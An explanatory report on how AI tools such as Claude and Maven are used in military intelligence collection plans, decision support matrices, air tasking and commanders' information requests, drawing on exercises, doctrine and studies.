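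The skill for collection plans tells Claude to ask some questions before it builds anything. It needs the level of headquarters, the unit, the name of the operation, any existing order or intelligence estimate, and the PIRs. It also needs the named areas of interest, which are places where the staff expects to see activity that will help answer a requirement. Claude then produces a workbook with three sheets:

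- an hour-by-hour chart of what each drone, radar or patrol is doing
- a breakdown of each PIR into essential elements of information, indicators and specific information requirements, with the latest time each answer is of value and the unit assigned to get it
- a cross-reference from each named area to the requirements and decisions it serves

The officers therefore supply the PIRs and the model breaks them down. The fault Bolton and Prescott stress most is requirements that serve no decision, and the table makes these easier to spot because their decision column is empty. But the model may fill that column with a plausible decision even when the PIR serves none, so someone who took part in the war game has to check it.

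Once the exercise began, the students gave Claude 40 reports, one at a time and word for word. After each one, Claude explained how the report fitted with earlier ones, what it meant for the PIRs and decision points, and how it changed the balance of evidence among five possible enemy plans. About every ten reports, Claude also updated a spreadsheet for the students to argue over.

In its final assessment, Claude put the chance of an enemy envelopment at 60–65% and the chance of a breakthrough on a different route at 30–35%. The students thought Claude gave too little weight to the heavy bridging equipment the enemy had moved to the second route. They kept Claude's estimate as a second opinion and waited to see what later reports would support. Noll and McConnell do not report which plan the enemy was following, and no group did the exercise without AI for comparison. The test shows that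 an LLM can keep 40 reports linked to a list of PIRs, but not whether this helped the students understand the enemy better.

Fighting headquarters are under pressure to adopt similar methods. *Outpacing the Pacing Threat* (Pharathikoune, 2026), published by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, gives corps and divisions a six-step roadmap for using AI in all their functions.

### European Command's digital matrix

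Until mid-2024, US European Command, the joint headquarters for American operations in Europe, used PowerPoint to track the requirements its commander had approved. Staff officers followed unit locations, readiness and supplies by hand and typed the results into the slides of the command's decision support matrix. By April 2025 the command had turned the matrix into software on a digital platform built mainly on Maven.

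In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, three members of its staff, Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), argue that this was worth doing because the American armed forces have put too much of their effort into speeding up strikes. A decision to hit a target depends on a few well-established conditions, such as whether a sensor still has the target in view, whether the lawyers have approved, and whether a suitable weapon is available. Committing a reserve or landing troops from the sea can depend on hundreds of conditions that affect one another, too many for a staff to keep track of by phone and email.

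The command's platform drew on more than 150 live data sources by April 2025. Engineers from the consultancy Booz Allen helped connect them, and the command trained its people, from new arrivals to experts, to handle data. The matrix kept its "if, and, then" form because the command wanted to copy its existing procedures into software before adding more advanced tools. Quinn and colleagues write that the new matrix makes decisions faster, but they give no before-and-after times. They also estimate that digitising other routine reports could save hundreds of staff hours a week.

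The AI agents in their article are mostly a proposal. In the introduction, Quinn and colleagues write as if the command already used agents, but in the detailed passages they describe what agents "should" and "could" do. They propose three uses:

- Planning: AI models generate and test courses of action, and planners keep refining them as conditions change.
- Monitoring: agents continuously check the commander's requirements about enemy and friendly forces, and alert the watch officer, who is on duty in the operations centre, when the commander needs to know something.
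- Follow-on tasks: once the commander has approved a course of action, AI tools send out fragmentary orders, update the map, give subordinate units their tasks and adjust the supply plan.

Quinn and colleagues also want agents to monitor the facts and assumptions behind a plan. This could be more useful than watching the matrix, which covers only the conditions for decisions the staff has foreseen. Suppose the division's planners assumed the river was too deep for enemy vehicles to ford. If the water drops after a dry week, no PIR has gone unanswered and no condition in the matrix has changed, but the plan no longer holds. An agent comparing river gauges with that assumption could warn the watch officer.

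It is not publicly known how much of this the command has built since. European Command is one of the first users of the Pentagon's Agent Network, but those agents produce options for commanders, which is not quite the same as monitoring a particular commander's approved list.

The data needed for friendly force conditions may also be improving. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that Maven was expanding into logistics, readiness and the disposition of forces, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). He added that the war with Iran had shown that the department needed a better view of its own munitions.

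### From a place on the map to a set of data

Quinn and colleagues also propose redefining the named area of interest. Staffs have traditionally drawn these areas on a map and sent drones or patrols to watch them. Under the proposal, a named area could instead be a set of data from intelligence, logistics, air defence and other systems. AI models would search the data for relevant information and flag it for a staff officer.

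At the river, the traditional named area is a stretch of the north road between 0200 and 0600. The data version might combine the enemy brigade's radio traffic, the movements of its fuel trucks, satellite pictures of its assembly area and the location of bridging equipment anywhere in the region. If the brigade took an unwatched forest track, the drone over the north road would miss it, but a model tracking the fuel trucks might still detect the move.

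A set of data cannot completely replace the map area, because a drone crew needs to know where to fly. It works best for deciding where to look next. If the data shows the fuel trucks turning south, the intelligence section moves the drone to the south road. Searching data also makes it harder for the staff to know when it has finished looking. A patrol's report that nothing used the north road before 0600 rules out much more than a model's failure to find anything unusual in a dozen data sources, because some of those sources may not have covered the brigade at all.

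### What software can test

The three conditions for committing the reserve brigade look simple enough to automate, but each leaves something for people to judge.

| Condition | What software can test | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's second-echelon brigade passes Phase Line Oak | How many vehicles matched to that brigade are past the line | Whether the column really is the brigade, and whether the enemy intends to keep going |
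| The reserve brigade has at least 80% of its fuel and ammunition | Whether the latest reported figures reach 80% | Whether 75% would be enough for this attack |
| Two crossing sites are open | Whether engineers last reported both as open | Whether both will stay open under fire until the brigade is across |

Even the parts that software can test need more exact rules than a slide does. A staff officer knows roughly what it means for a brigade to pass a line, but software needs a number. If one vehicle is enough, a reconnaissance patrol will trigger the alert. If the rule is 60% of the brigade's vehicles, the alert may come long after the head of the column has crossed. If the fuel condition uses an average, three battalions with 95%, 95% and 50% of their fuel will meet it at 80%, although one could run out of fuel during the attack. The staff has to settle these rules with the commander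 during planning because they affect when the alert comes.

Enemy intent is harder to track because software and drones can't observe it directly. The division therefore treats the crossing of Phase Line Oak as a sign that the enemy brigade is committed. An enemy who guesses that the division is waiting for this move could send a column of decoys past Oak to draw out the reserve. The commander would then be wrong to act on the software's report, even though vehicles had in fact crossed the line.

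The disagreement over bridging equipment in Noll and McConnell's exercise was also about intent. Claude and the students had the same reports and agreed on where the equipment was, but not on why an enemy would put it there.

A matrix with more conditions is more likely to contain an error. If each condition has a 99% chance of being shown correctly and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 97% with three conditions and about 37% with 100. A theatre headquarters with hundreds of conditions in one decision should therefore expect a few to be wrong at any moment. Its staff needs to know which ones matter enough to check by hand before the commander acts.

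### Old and missing data

An alert's accuracy also depends on how recent its data are. Suppose the reserve brigade reports at 1800 that it has 82% of its fuel, then runs its engines through a cold night and uses 1% an hour. By 0300 it has 73%, but the matrix still shows 82% and marks the fuel condition as met. When the enemy brigade passes Oak, the software alerts the watch officer that all the conditions are met, and the commander may send a brigade with less fuel than the plan requires.

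Missing data can have the opposite effect. If the engineers at the second crossing site lose their radio, the software may treat the site as closed and never send the alert, although the bridge is fine. The watch officer may then assume that nothing has happened. A digital matrix needs the rule that Randolph House gave his scouts in 1991, so that silence from an important source triggers its own alert.

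The status chart that Joint Staff J7 reproduces already has a suitable mark, "not assessed". Software can apply it by giving each fact an expiry time, after which the condition reverts to "not assessed" until a new report arrives. The right expiry time depends on how fast the fact changes. A column moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in half an hour, so a sighting that old is weak evidence of whether it has reached Oak. A fuel figure for a parked brigade might stay accurate for several hours. Artillery can close a crossing site in seconds, so any report about the site is doubtful once the shelling starts.

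An American headquarters gets its fuel and ammunition figures from logistics status reports, which give a unit's stocks, rate of use and expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. The Army Software Factory, a unit that writes software for soldiers, is developing a digital version called LOG TAK. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest feeding its data into Maven, so that the matrix could show near-current stocks instead of the previous night's.

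Allied headquarters also face the difficulty of moving data between national systems. NATO staff began training on their version of Maven in August 2025. Defense News' *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026) quotes the head of the alliance's Maven task force as saying that by June 2026 it exchanged data with more than ten other NATO systems. France is developing a rival called Arcadia, and Britain is working on a similar system. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, said Maven had not adopted NATO's networking standards. Palantir replied that the software complies with the principles of those standards and that the company is seeking certification. If the reserve brigade at the river were French, its fuel figure might have to pass from Arcadia to Maven before the matrix could use it, and if that transfer failed, staff would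 not know whether the condition had been met.

### Who may change a PIR

Since the commander of an American division or corps approves the PIRs, it follows that changing one needs the commander's approval too. The intelligence section does the drafting and upkeep. Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025), in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps*, think it often shares out this work badly. Many sections leave the PIRs to one group of officers, and Army doctrine gives little detail on who else should contribute. Cline and colleagues, writing for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, would assign the work like this:

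| Part of the intelligence section | Its job |
|---|---|
| Intelligence planners | Help create the PIRs and link them to the commander's decision points |
| Fusion cell, usually the largest group of analysts | Leads the writing of PIRs and indicators, and assesses whether the PIRs are working |
| Specialists in one type of source, such as imagery or radio intercepts | Write the specific information requirements |
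| Collection management team | Oversees those requirements and turns them into tasks for sensors and patrols |
| Current operations officers | Watch collection as it happens and judge whether it is helping the commander decide |

The chiefs of the fusion cell and of the wider analysis element review a draft priority intelligence requirement (PIR) before it goes to the senior intelligence officer. This takes time, but the staff needs the whole chain only when the PIR itself changes. Suppose an analyst learns that the enemy brigade is taking the south road. The commander still wants to know whether the brigade will pass Phase Line Oak, so the staff can write a new specific information requirement and move the drone without going back to the commander.

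AI can safely do more with indicators than with the PIRs themselves. A model could suggest a new indicator every few minutes, and analysts could accept or reject it within a plan that the commander has already approved. But a new PIR takes drones and analysts away from questions that the commander has ranked as important.

Cline and colleagues report that observers of American exercises have found headquarters updating their priority intelligence requirements (PIRs) too seldom, so collection still follows an old plan. But they also report that the collection management team is often short of people in large-scale combat, and that continuously creating, refining and assessing PIRs overwhelms it unless the rest of the section helps. Software could take over some of that work, but it could also add to it if a person has to review every suggested change.

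### How much time faster staff work saves

This example, with invented times, shows where faster staff work helps. Suppose the division has moved its reserve brigade closer to the river, so the brigade now needs three hours instead of four to cross and reach its attack position. It must be in place by the time the enemy brigade reaches the division's main defences, which still takes six hours from Phase Line Oak. Collection means sending a drone to the road and watching long enough to identify and count the column. The example assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the commander decides at once.

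| Step | Without AI (hours) | With AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 2 | 2 |
| Processing, analysis and briefing | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Writing orders | 2 | 0.5 |
| Movement | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 5.75 |

Without AI, a division that sends its drone when the enemy reaches Oak gets the reserve into place 3.5 hours late. To be on time, it would have to start earlier, on a less certain sign such as fuel trucks arriving at the enemy's assembly area. With AI, it can wait until the enemy reaches Oak and still get the reserve into place 15 minutes early.

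The Fort Polk officers found AI-generated time and distance calculations that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. An error that large in the reserve's movement time would put it in position after the enemy had arrived.

The latest time information is of value also changes. Staffs calculate it by counting back from when the reserve must be in place, allowing time for everything that follows the commander receiving the answer. Without AI, orders take two hours and movement takes three, so the answer must arrive at least 5 hours before. With AI, orders take half an hour and movement still takes three hours, which reduces this to 3.5 hours. Faster analysis does not affect this deadline, because analysis comes before the answer, but it does let staffs use later sightings. The drone's report had to reach the analysts 7.5 hours before the reserve was due in place, and now it can reach them 3.75 hours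 before.

Collection and movement take five hours, however fast the staff works. AI has already cut staff work from 4.5 hours to 45 minutes, so even instant analysis and orders would save only another 45 minutes. The division would gain more by having a drone over the road before the enemy brigade sets out, which could save most of the two hours for collection. The division could also build another bridge or move the reserve even closer. As staff work gets faster, it matters more where the commander puts sensors and forces in advance.

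The half hour for orders is optimistic unless the staff has prepared. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade at Fort Polk, as saying that AI let it send out a warning order in under half an hour. His staff officers said it took up to an hour. But a warning order only tells units what to prepare for. The brigade's three full orders each took about 23 hours to plan and write, although an AI tool produced the first draft of one of them within 30 minutes of a plans officer talking through the operation. A division could send a full order in half an hour only if it had followed Bolton and Prescott's advice and already written most of the order for that decision point.

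The evidence on the analysis step covers volume but not speed. Bell said AI processed all of the more than 25,000 spot reports the intelligence section received in ten days, or about 100 an hour. Bell did not say how long a report took to reach the commander or how many reports mattered.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

A fixed schedule can cancel out faster analysis. The American armed forces plan most of their air strikes in a cycle of 72 hours, a length that dates from the Vietnam War and that an Air Force manual reaffirmed in 2024. A new cycle produces an air tasking order, the list of missions to fly, for each 24-hour period. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out its stages:

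| Stage | Hours before the missions begin | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Outside their proposal |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | One shared set of data replaces separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | Planners see available weapons and crews in one place; software drafts the schedule |
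| Writing and sending the order | 18 to 12 | Software fills in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling details |

The target list closes 36 hours before the missions begin, and for most targets, information that arrives later is in effect too late. If a drone finds an enemy headquarters 30 hours before the missions, the target has missed the list, even if an analyst confirms it in three minutes. The headquarters planning the missions can send one of the few aircraft it keeps on call for unexpected targets and make some late swaps, but it struggles to rearrange dozens of targets at a day or two's notice. One of the two authors saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

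The list closes so early because changing one mission affects many others. An aircraft sent to a new target leaves its old one uncovered. It may also need a different weapon, another tanker to refuel from and a new escort, each taken from some other mission. Planners can seldom work through this in the time available. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could do it in minutes and offer planners several options. They project that with such a tool, which nobody has built, allocating aircraft would take a few hours, including human review, compared with 12 to 18 hours now.

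If the estimate is right, planners would not need to close the target list once a day. They could add a target when an analyst confirms it and rework the schedule each time, as parcel companies do. The stages that AI might speed up add up to 60 hours, but they overlap, so they take 48 hours of the cycle. The other 24 hours are split between guidance at the start, which takes 12, and the 12 hours between the order and the first missions. Even with instant planning, going from new guidance to a strike would take about a day. A target that needed no new guidance might be added to the schedule as late as 12 hours before the first missions.

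Air planners already have a way to choose targets late without disrupting flying units' preparations. Units usually promise a set number of sorties a day, with each aircraft carrying a general-purpose load of weapons, before anyone knows the exact targets. Mechanics and crews can then prepare while the headquarters waits to assign targets. The planners have to go back to the unit only if a target needs a special weapon. An intelligence section could manage its drones in the same way, by fixing their flying hours one day in advance and choosing which roads to watch as late as possible.

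### How often to revise

Faster software makes it easy to revise requirements more often than anyone can answer them. Collection in the river example takes two hours. If the commander changed the top PIR every hour, the drone would leave each road before identifying anything, and the division would use all its flying hours without answering any of its PIRs. When PIRs need the same drone, each has to stay in place long enough for the drone to collect the answer. AI does little to shorten that time, because the drone spends most of it flying and watching.

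Subordinate units also need time. Under American doctrine, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to the units below. The brigade at Fort Polk kept to this rule for all three of its orders. According to Bell, AI helped it to finish one set of defensive orders 72 hours ahead, whereas brigades usually publish them at about the time enemy reconnaissance arrives. The battalions had time to put in every planned obstacle, add others and rehearse. Bell said the defence then held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. This is a commander's account of one exercise, with no comparable brigade working without AI, but it shows that every headquarters that plans faster will have a choice between keeping the time it saves and giving it to subordinate units.

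In the river example, the division can either use the extra hour and a half to wait for the enemy's move to become clear, or decide at the same time as before and give the reserve brigade that time to prepare. Waiting makes sense if the main danger is deception, and deciding sooner makes sense if the crossing is difficult and the brigade has not rehearsed it.

AI reduces the staff work of changing a plan, but not the work of the units that carry it out. The Fort Polk officers say each refinement used to mean correcting timelines, task lists and synchronisation charts, and that AI took over much of this. A company that had laid its mines on one road still had to move them to another. Because changes now take its own staff less work, a headquarters may order them more freely. The officers want a headquarters to have version control and a named person to check each type of document before it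 adopts AI. These measures also help with requirements, because they help keep drone crews from wasting flights on outdated PIRs.

A sensible compromise is to revise the lower levels of the collection plan continuously but change the PIRs only for specific reasons. Staffs can remove a PIR once the commander has made the decision it supported, or once an answer would arrive too late to matter. Software can check for both conditions and propose the deletion. Staffs also have reason to add a PIR when an assumption proves wrong. This approach would clear out the old requirements that staffs habitually leave in place, without sending collectors a new list every hour.

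Some changes are urgent because the enemy does something that nobody foresaw. House's trench in 1991 was an urgent case that no requirement covered. A commander in that position may be right to pull a drone off the north road immediately. The matrix could help by showing which PIR would lose its coverage, for how long, and whether its answer would then come too late for the decision about the reserve.

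## Do commanders ask for different information once AI is in use?

The approved list of requirements covers only part of what commanders want to know. They also ask their staffs ordinary questions all day, such as how much fuel a brigade has, whether a bridge is open or why a report looks odd. AI could change these questions in three ways. Commanders might ask for status less often, because they can look it up. They might ask more questions, because each answer takes less work. Or they might ask less about what is happening and more about what it means, how sure the staff is, and what would happen if they acted differently.

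Researchers would have to record and sort commanders' questions before and after a headquarters adopted AI to test these ideas. Officers at European Command, analysts at Georgetown University and a scholar published by the US Army War College have written the fullest accounts of the change, but none of them presents such data. They report what they have seen or expect, and all of them write about American forces.

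### Earlier attempts to measure the need

The US Army studied commanders' information needs long before the current AI systems, in three large experiments at a test site at Fort Lewis, Washington, in 1989 and 1990. The first two examined commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) at brigade level, and the third examined CCIRs for intelligence work in a division. *Commander's critical information requirements and how to determine them* (1991), a Pacific Northwest Laboratory paper, explains the work by developers' need to know which information automated systems should put first. Developers who work this way treat the commander's needs as fixed. But Kahan and colleagues had already found that those needs depend on the commander's image of the battle, so software that changes the image should change the needs too.

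In *Command Information Requirements on the AirLand Battlefield*, a thesis from the Army's staff college, Schvader found that generals and student officers disagreed about which information was critical. Researchers who compare one commander's questions before AI with another's afterwards will therefore partly measure the difference between the two people.

*Assessing Battle Command Information Requirements and the Military Decision Making Process* (Lickteig, Sterling and colleagues, 1998) describes a trial that came closer to what a study of AI would need. At Fort Knox, Kentucky, in December 1997, twenty soldiers led by a lieutenant colonel acted as a battalion task force in three simulated missions, using displays meant to represent the technology of 2010 to 2015. After each mission, the soldiers and a group of observers rated how well the displays met the commander's needs on mission,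 enemy, terrain, troops and time. Overall, they rated the needs as met or nearly met, and no item came close to a rating of "Exceeded". Both groups also rated most parts of the military decision-making process as "Unchanged", although the soldiers reported more change than the observers did. Many of the soldiers said they still carried out the steps, but less formally.

Lickteig and colleagues call these results exploratory. The trial had no proper control group, its staff was formed just for the occasion, and only the commander had long experience with digital systems. The researchers were not surprised that so little changed, because nobody had written new procedures and people fell back on the old ones. The same could happen with AI. A staff that receives Maven but keeps its old briefing schedule may go on answering the old questions.

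The five headings would also hide one of the most important changes here, a shift from asking for facts to asking how certain they are. "Where is the enemy brigade?" and "How sure are we that it is the enemy brigade?" both belong under "enemy". A study of AI would have to sort questions both by subject and by what the commander wants done with the facts.

### Looking up the status

European Command began its digital work with four rules. One is that everyone in the command should be able to understand what is happening "without a briefing", as Quinn and colleagues put it. Another is that live data should be the standard. If the rules work, a commander can check a display to find the reserve brigade instead of calling the operations centre. But the rules are aims, and Quinn and colleagues do not report whether commanders now ask for status updates less often.

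Other headquarters have made part of this change. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, several American headquarters led by three- and four-star officers already brief straight from Maven's displays instead of making slides. Commanders still get a briefing, but the data is current and they can ask for a different view on the spot.

The 4th Infantry Division has been testing Next Generation Command and Control. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel says the division's commander now gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data", according to Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*. But after the division-scale trial in July, the commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized", according to DVIDS's *Army leaders*.

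Raw data can also prompt new questions. If the display at the river shows the reserve brigade with 70% of its fuel, the commander no longer has to ask for the figure, but may want to know why it has dropped since the evening, when the tankers will arrive and whether it includes fuel still on the trucks. An officer preparing a briefing might have found out the answers in advance. Randolph House had detailed overlays of the Iraqi positions in 1991, and a detail on them made him ask about the trench. A good display will probably remove most requests for numbers but far fewer requests for explanations.

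Even a clear fall in requests would be hard to interpret. A commander who used to call the operations centre twice a night about fuel might now check the screen ten times. Judging by the call log alone, the commander would seem to have lost interest in fuel, when that interest had grown. A fair count would have to include searches and screen views as well as calls.

### Cheaper questions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle in AI decision-support systems. Better tools make data easier to explore, so users want more sources connected, and the larger collection makes the tools more useful still. They present this cycle as a general pattern and do not measure it.

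Other signs of growing demand are weaker. Major General Cogbill, who commands the 11th Airborne Division, told a symposium in Honolulu in May 2026 that younger soldiers "want access to everything", according to EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026). He was talking about how to train soldiers to use data, so his remark is weak evidence of what generals ask. Osborn's *C-2 Essay* reports a Pentagon figure that the department gained about 1.42 million AI users in a year, an increase of 1,775%, which implies that it started with about 80,000. The figure counts people in all kinds of jobs and does not measure how many questions they asked or what they asked about.

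A staff's workload depends on how many questions it gets as well as how long each takes to answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a division's staff answers 40 questions a day and spends half an hour on each, for a total of 20 hours. If AI cuts the time to five minutes per question, the same 40 questions take 3 hours and 20 minutes. But if people respond by asking six times as many, the staff is back to 20 hours.

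The added questions would strain the drones more than the staff. AI does not shorten flights, so if one question in ten needs a two-hour flight, an increase from 40 questions a day to 240 would raise daily flying time from 8 hours to 48. Casual questions could use up the flights that the commander's approved list is supposed to ration. One solution is to let people search existing data freely but require the usual approval for any question that needs new collection.

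RAND's *Information Sharing Among Military Headquarters* (2004), a joint American and British study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, models a similar trade-off. It treats headquarters as points in a network and calculates how sharing reports affects what each one knows. Sharing helps by filling gaps and confirming facts, but it also costs time, in two ways:

- Unneeded information does most of its harm early. The first few irrelevant sources get in the way the most, and each further source adds less. The formula for this cost is 1 − e^(−am), where m is the number of irrelevant sources and a sets how fast the cost rises.
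- Extra reports on something the headquarters does need cost little at first. The cost then climbs steeply as they pile up, and finally levels off.

The model combines the two into one overload penalty between 0 and 1, and multiplies the benefit of sharing by 1 minus that penalty. If the benefit is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.1, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If connecting more sources then raises the benefit to 0.9 but the penalty to 0.4, the result falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the headquarters is worse off even though it has more useful information. RAND worked this out in a spreadsheet and did not test it on real staffs. The shapes of the curves are reasonable assumptions about overload, but nobody can use them to work out how many questions are too many.

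### From the picture to its meaning

The argument that commanders ask different kinds of questions once AI is in use comes mainly from Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College Press. Pfaff watched the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI for targeting over four years, and argues that the staff's role shifts from assembling a picture of the situation to interpreting it. Software does much of the sorting of data, matching of signals and spotting of anomalies, and may suggest explanations. The staff then spends more time testing what the picture means, deciding what matters and judging how much risk to accept.

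In Pfaff's example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers in the operations centre think the formation could be a feint, or could be protecting something valuable, such as air defences or a command post. They have the model search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. The model also checks earlier reports for a precedent and revises its assessment as more evidence comes in.

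Pfaff calls this abductive reasoning, which means looking for the most plausible explanation of a surprising fact. Induction instead generalizes from repeated observations. If enemy vehicles have attacked every time they moved in a V formation, a staff will expect an attack when it next sees that formation. The rule doesn't help the staff interpret a formation nobody has seen before.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty* to explain which questions machines can take over. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and computing power often help to find it. Identifying a vehicle or matching a signal to a known transmitter is a puzzle. Mysteries involve matters such as intent, deception and how an enemy will adapt. More data may not solve them, and it can be hard to tell whether anyone has found the answer.

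At the river, "Is this column the second-echelon brigade?" is a puzzle, while "Does the enemy mean to commit it here, or to draw out our reserve?" is a mystery. The division's decision support matrix replaces the mystery with another puzzle, whether the brigade has passed Phase Line Oak. Software can answer that quickly, which leaves the staff more time to ask whether passing the line still indicates what the planners thought it would.

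The mix of questions reaching the staff could change even if commanders became no more curious about meaning. Suppose a commander asks the staff 30 puzzles and 10 mysteries a day, then gets a new display that lets him or her answer 25 of the puzzles without the staff. The staff now receives 15 questions a day. The share that are mysteries has risen from a quarter to two-thirds, although the commander still asks 10 of them. Staff officers who say their work has become more about interpretation could therefore be right even if what the commander wants to know hasn't changed.

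More data can make a staff less certain. Pfaff points to an effect called dilation, in which relevant information widens the range of possible probabilities. Suppose analysts put the chance of a real attack at 50%. An informant then says the attack is real, but the analysts know only that this informant tells the truth somewhere between 20% and 90% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. The chance of an attack could now be anything from 20% to 90%. The analysts would learn more by checking the informant's record than by asking for another count of vehicles.

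Pfaff's contrast between old and new staffs is probably too sharp. Pfaff admits that the older system in the monograph is a deliberate straw man, and that real headquarters had already improved on it. Commanders also asked what things meant long before AI, as House did about the trench. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that some American staffs now spend a larger share of their time on questions about meaning. *The Machine Staff*, in War on the Rocks, makes a compatible proposal about staffing, that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely preserve the part that coordinates it and answers for it, but it does not document what commanders have asked.

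"What if" questions may grow fastest, because they used to take so much work to answer. To find out what would happen if the reserve crossed at 0400 instead of 0600, planners had to rework movement tables, fuel and artillery support by hand. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* reports that Ellis described AI-fuelled modelling tools as one benefit of putting the 4th Division's data in one place. With such a tool, a commander could examine a dozen crossing times as quickly as planners once examined one.

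Pfaff warns that planning tools built on LLMs often lack mapping and calculation functions, so they guess how terrain will affect movement. A dozen quick answers could all rest on the same wrong guess. Commanders may not discover the mistake through experience either, because they carry out only one plan, and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available.

### Detailed data on friendly forces

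Planners often have to answer "what if" with very specific facts about their own side. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give four examples of "last-minute questions", simplified from their own experience:

- Are the aircraft assigned to this mission certified to use this weapon?
- Half of a ship's missile launch cells have just failed. Which versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile are in the cells that still work?
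- Are there external fuel tanks available to give these aircraft more range?
- If planners swap one weapon for another, are the crews qualified to use it?

Planners asked such questions before AI and phoned a squadron or a ship for the answer. Software needs far more of these facts, and earlier. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example of the two pilots, the target requires four long-range missiles and each aircraft can carry two, so both pilots must be qualified. A planner who already has that pair in mind needs to check only two qualifications, but a program that compares 20 pilots across five weapons needs data on 100, all up to date before anyone asks. Much of the new demand for friendly-force data therefore comes from the software rather than commanders.

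The level of detail is also new to many headquarters. For air planning, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want data on each airframe, each crew member's qualifications, and weapons by location and exact variant. They argue that these records, which squadrons tend to think of as local and administrative, have become "warfighting information" because a plan can fail without them.

The US Army's I Corps ran into a related problem in a 2022 exercise meant to test small, scattered command posts. The exercise used material that armies normally send around, such as PDFs, slides, emails and calendar invitations. According to Defense One's *The Army's Distributed Command Posts of the Future* (2022), the corps's IT team discovered how much of the Army's plans depended on turning this material into structured data. The problem remained three years later, when Ellis wrote in *How the Army Is Putting the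 Commander Back in Command and Control* (2025) that the Army had plenty of data but struggled to get it to the right place in a usable format.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think units have reason to fear that outsiders will misread their data or find mistakes in it, but say the units should help decide how the software takes in and uses the data instead of restricting access. For example, a squadron might list a pilot as "available" when it means only that the pilot is on the base. If the squadron helps set up the data feed, it can add a separate entry for whether the pilot has rested enough to fly.

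This addresses the fear of misreading well, but it does less for the fear of embarrassment, because a squadron with inaccurate records still has a reason to keep them private. Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum instead requires the services to keep catalogues of their data and of how to get access to it, and puts the Pentagon's AI office in charge of enforcement. An order can open a spreadsheet to other users, but somebody in the squadron still has to keep it correct. Commanders would probably get better data if they did not hold corrected mistakes against the unit.

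Security is another difficulty, since a single store of data on missile stocks and pilots' qualifications would be very useful to an enemy. Osborn reports that David Jedynak of Curtiss-Wright, a company that sells military computing equipment, suggests requiring credentials from an AI system, as from a human user, and dividing up the data so that one breach does not expose all of it. But a model that cannot open one part of the data will answer without it, and the person reading the answer may not notice that anything is missing.

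### Questions about the machine's answer

A commander who doubts a briefing can ask the analyst where a fact came from. Commanders should question AI output the same way, but there may be nobody in the room who knows how the software produced it. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong.

| Question | What the answer might be at the river | The mistake if nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this come from? | Two reports of the column both rely on the same drone video | The staff counts one sighting as two |
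| How old is it? | The report that both crossings are open was written before the last bombardment | The reserve drives to a bridge that is no longer there |
| How sure is the system, and of what? | It is 95% sure that the vehicles are armoured, but has no score for which brigade they belong to | The commander feels 95% sure that this is the second-echelon brigade |
| What was left out? | A patrol saw inflatable decoys, but its report is in a file the model cannot open | The commander assumes that no one has seen any decoys |

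RAND's model of information sharing gives old reports less weight and lowers a headquarters' knowledge score when facts are missing. It also separates random error, which scatters reports around the truth, from bias, which pushes them all in the same direction. The model adds the squared bias to the variance (the square of the typical random error) and compares the total with the worst possible total.

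Suppose a drone's misaligned map places the enemy column 2 kilometres too far west, and its reports also have a typical random error of 1 kilometre. The total squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. If the worst possible total is 25, the knowledge score is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8, where 1 is perfect knowledge. Even if the commander asked for enough extra reports from the same drone to remove all the random error, the score would rise only to 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. If the commander asked about the source instead and the map was corrected, the score would rise to 1 − 1/25 = 0.96.

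Confidence is the hardest of the four to check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a model can give a wrong label with high confidence, and that operators generally lack tools that would alert them when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Pfaff suggests an indirect check, tracking how often a model receives data unlike its training data. A model can also be right for a bad reason. Pfaff describes an image classifier that seemed good at telling huskies from wolves until researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. A staff could similarly ask whether a model recognises tanks themselves or the kind of road they were on in its training pictures.

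It is not clear that commanders will ask such questions more often. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that people may assume the software has already cross-checked everything, even though generations of officers learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they were told. Questions about sources would then become rarer just as they became more useful. According to Osborn, commanders' updates under General Ronald Clark of US Army Pacific begin with a "data minute" about ways to use generative AI and agents. That shows interest in what AI could do, but not whether commanders question the particular answers it gives.

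Asking what was left out will matter more as software filters more of the traffic. Jedynak asks how to slow the flow to a rate people can absorb, and any method will hold some things back. In an older headquarters, a chief of staff or a watch officer decided what to withhold, and the commander could ask that person about it. Software needs to keep a record that the commander can check instead. If each summary linked to the reports it omitted, an officer at the river could find the one from the patrol that had seen the decoys, provided the system was allowed to show that the file existed.

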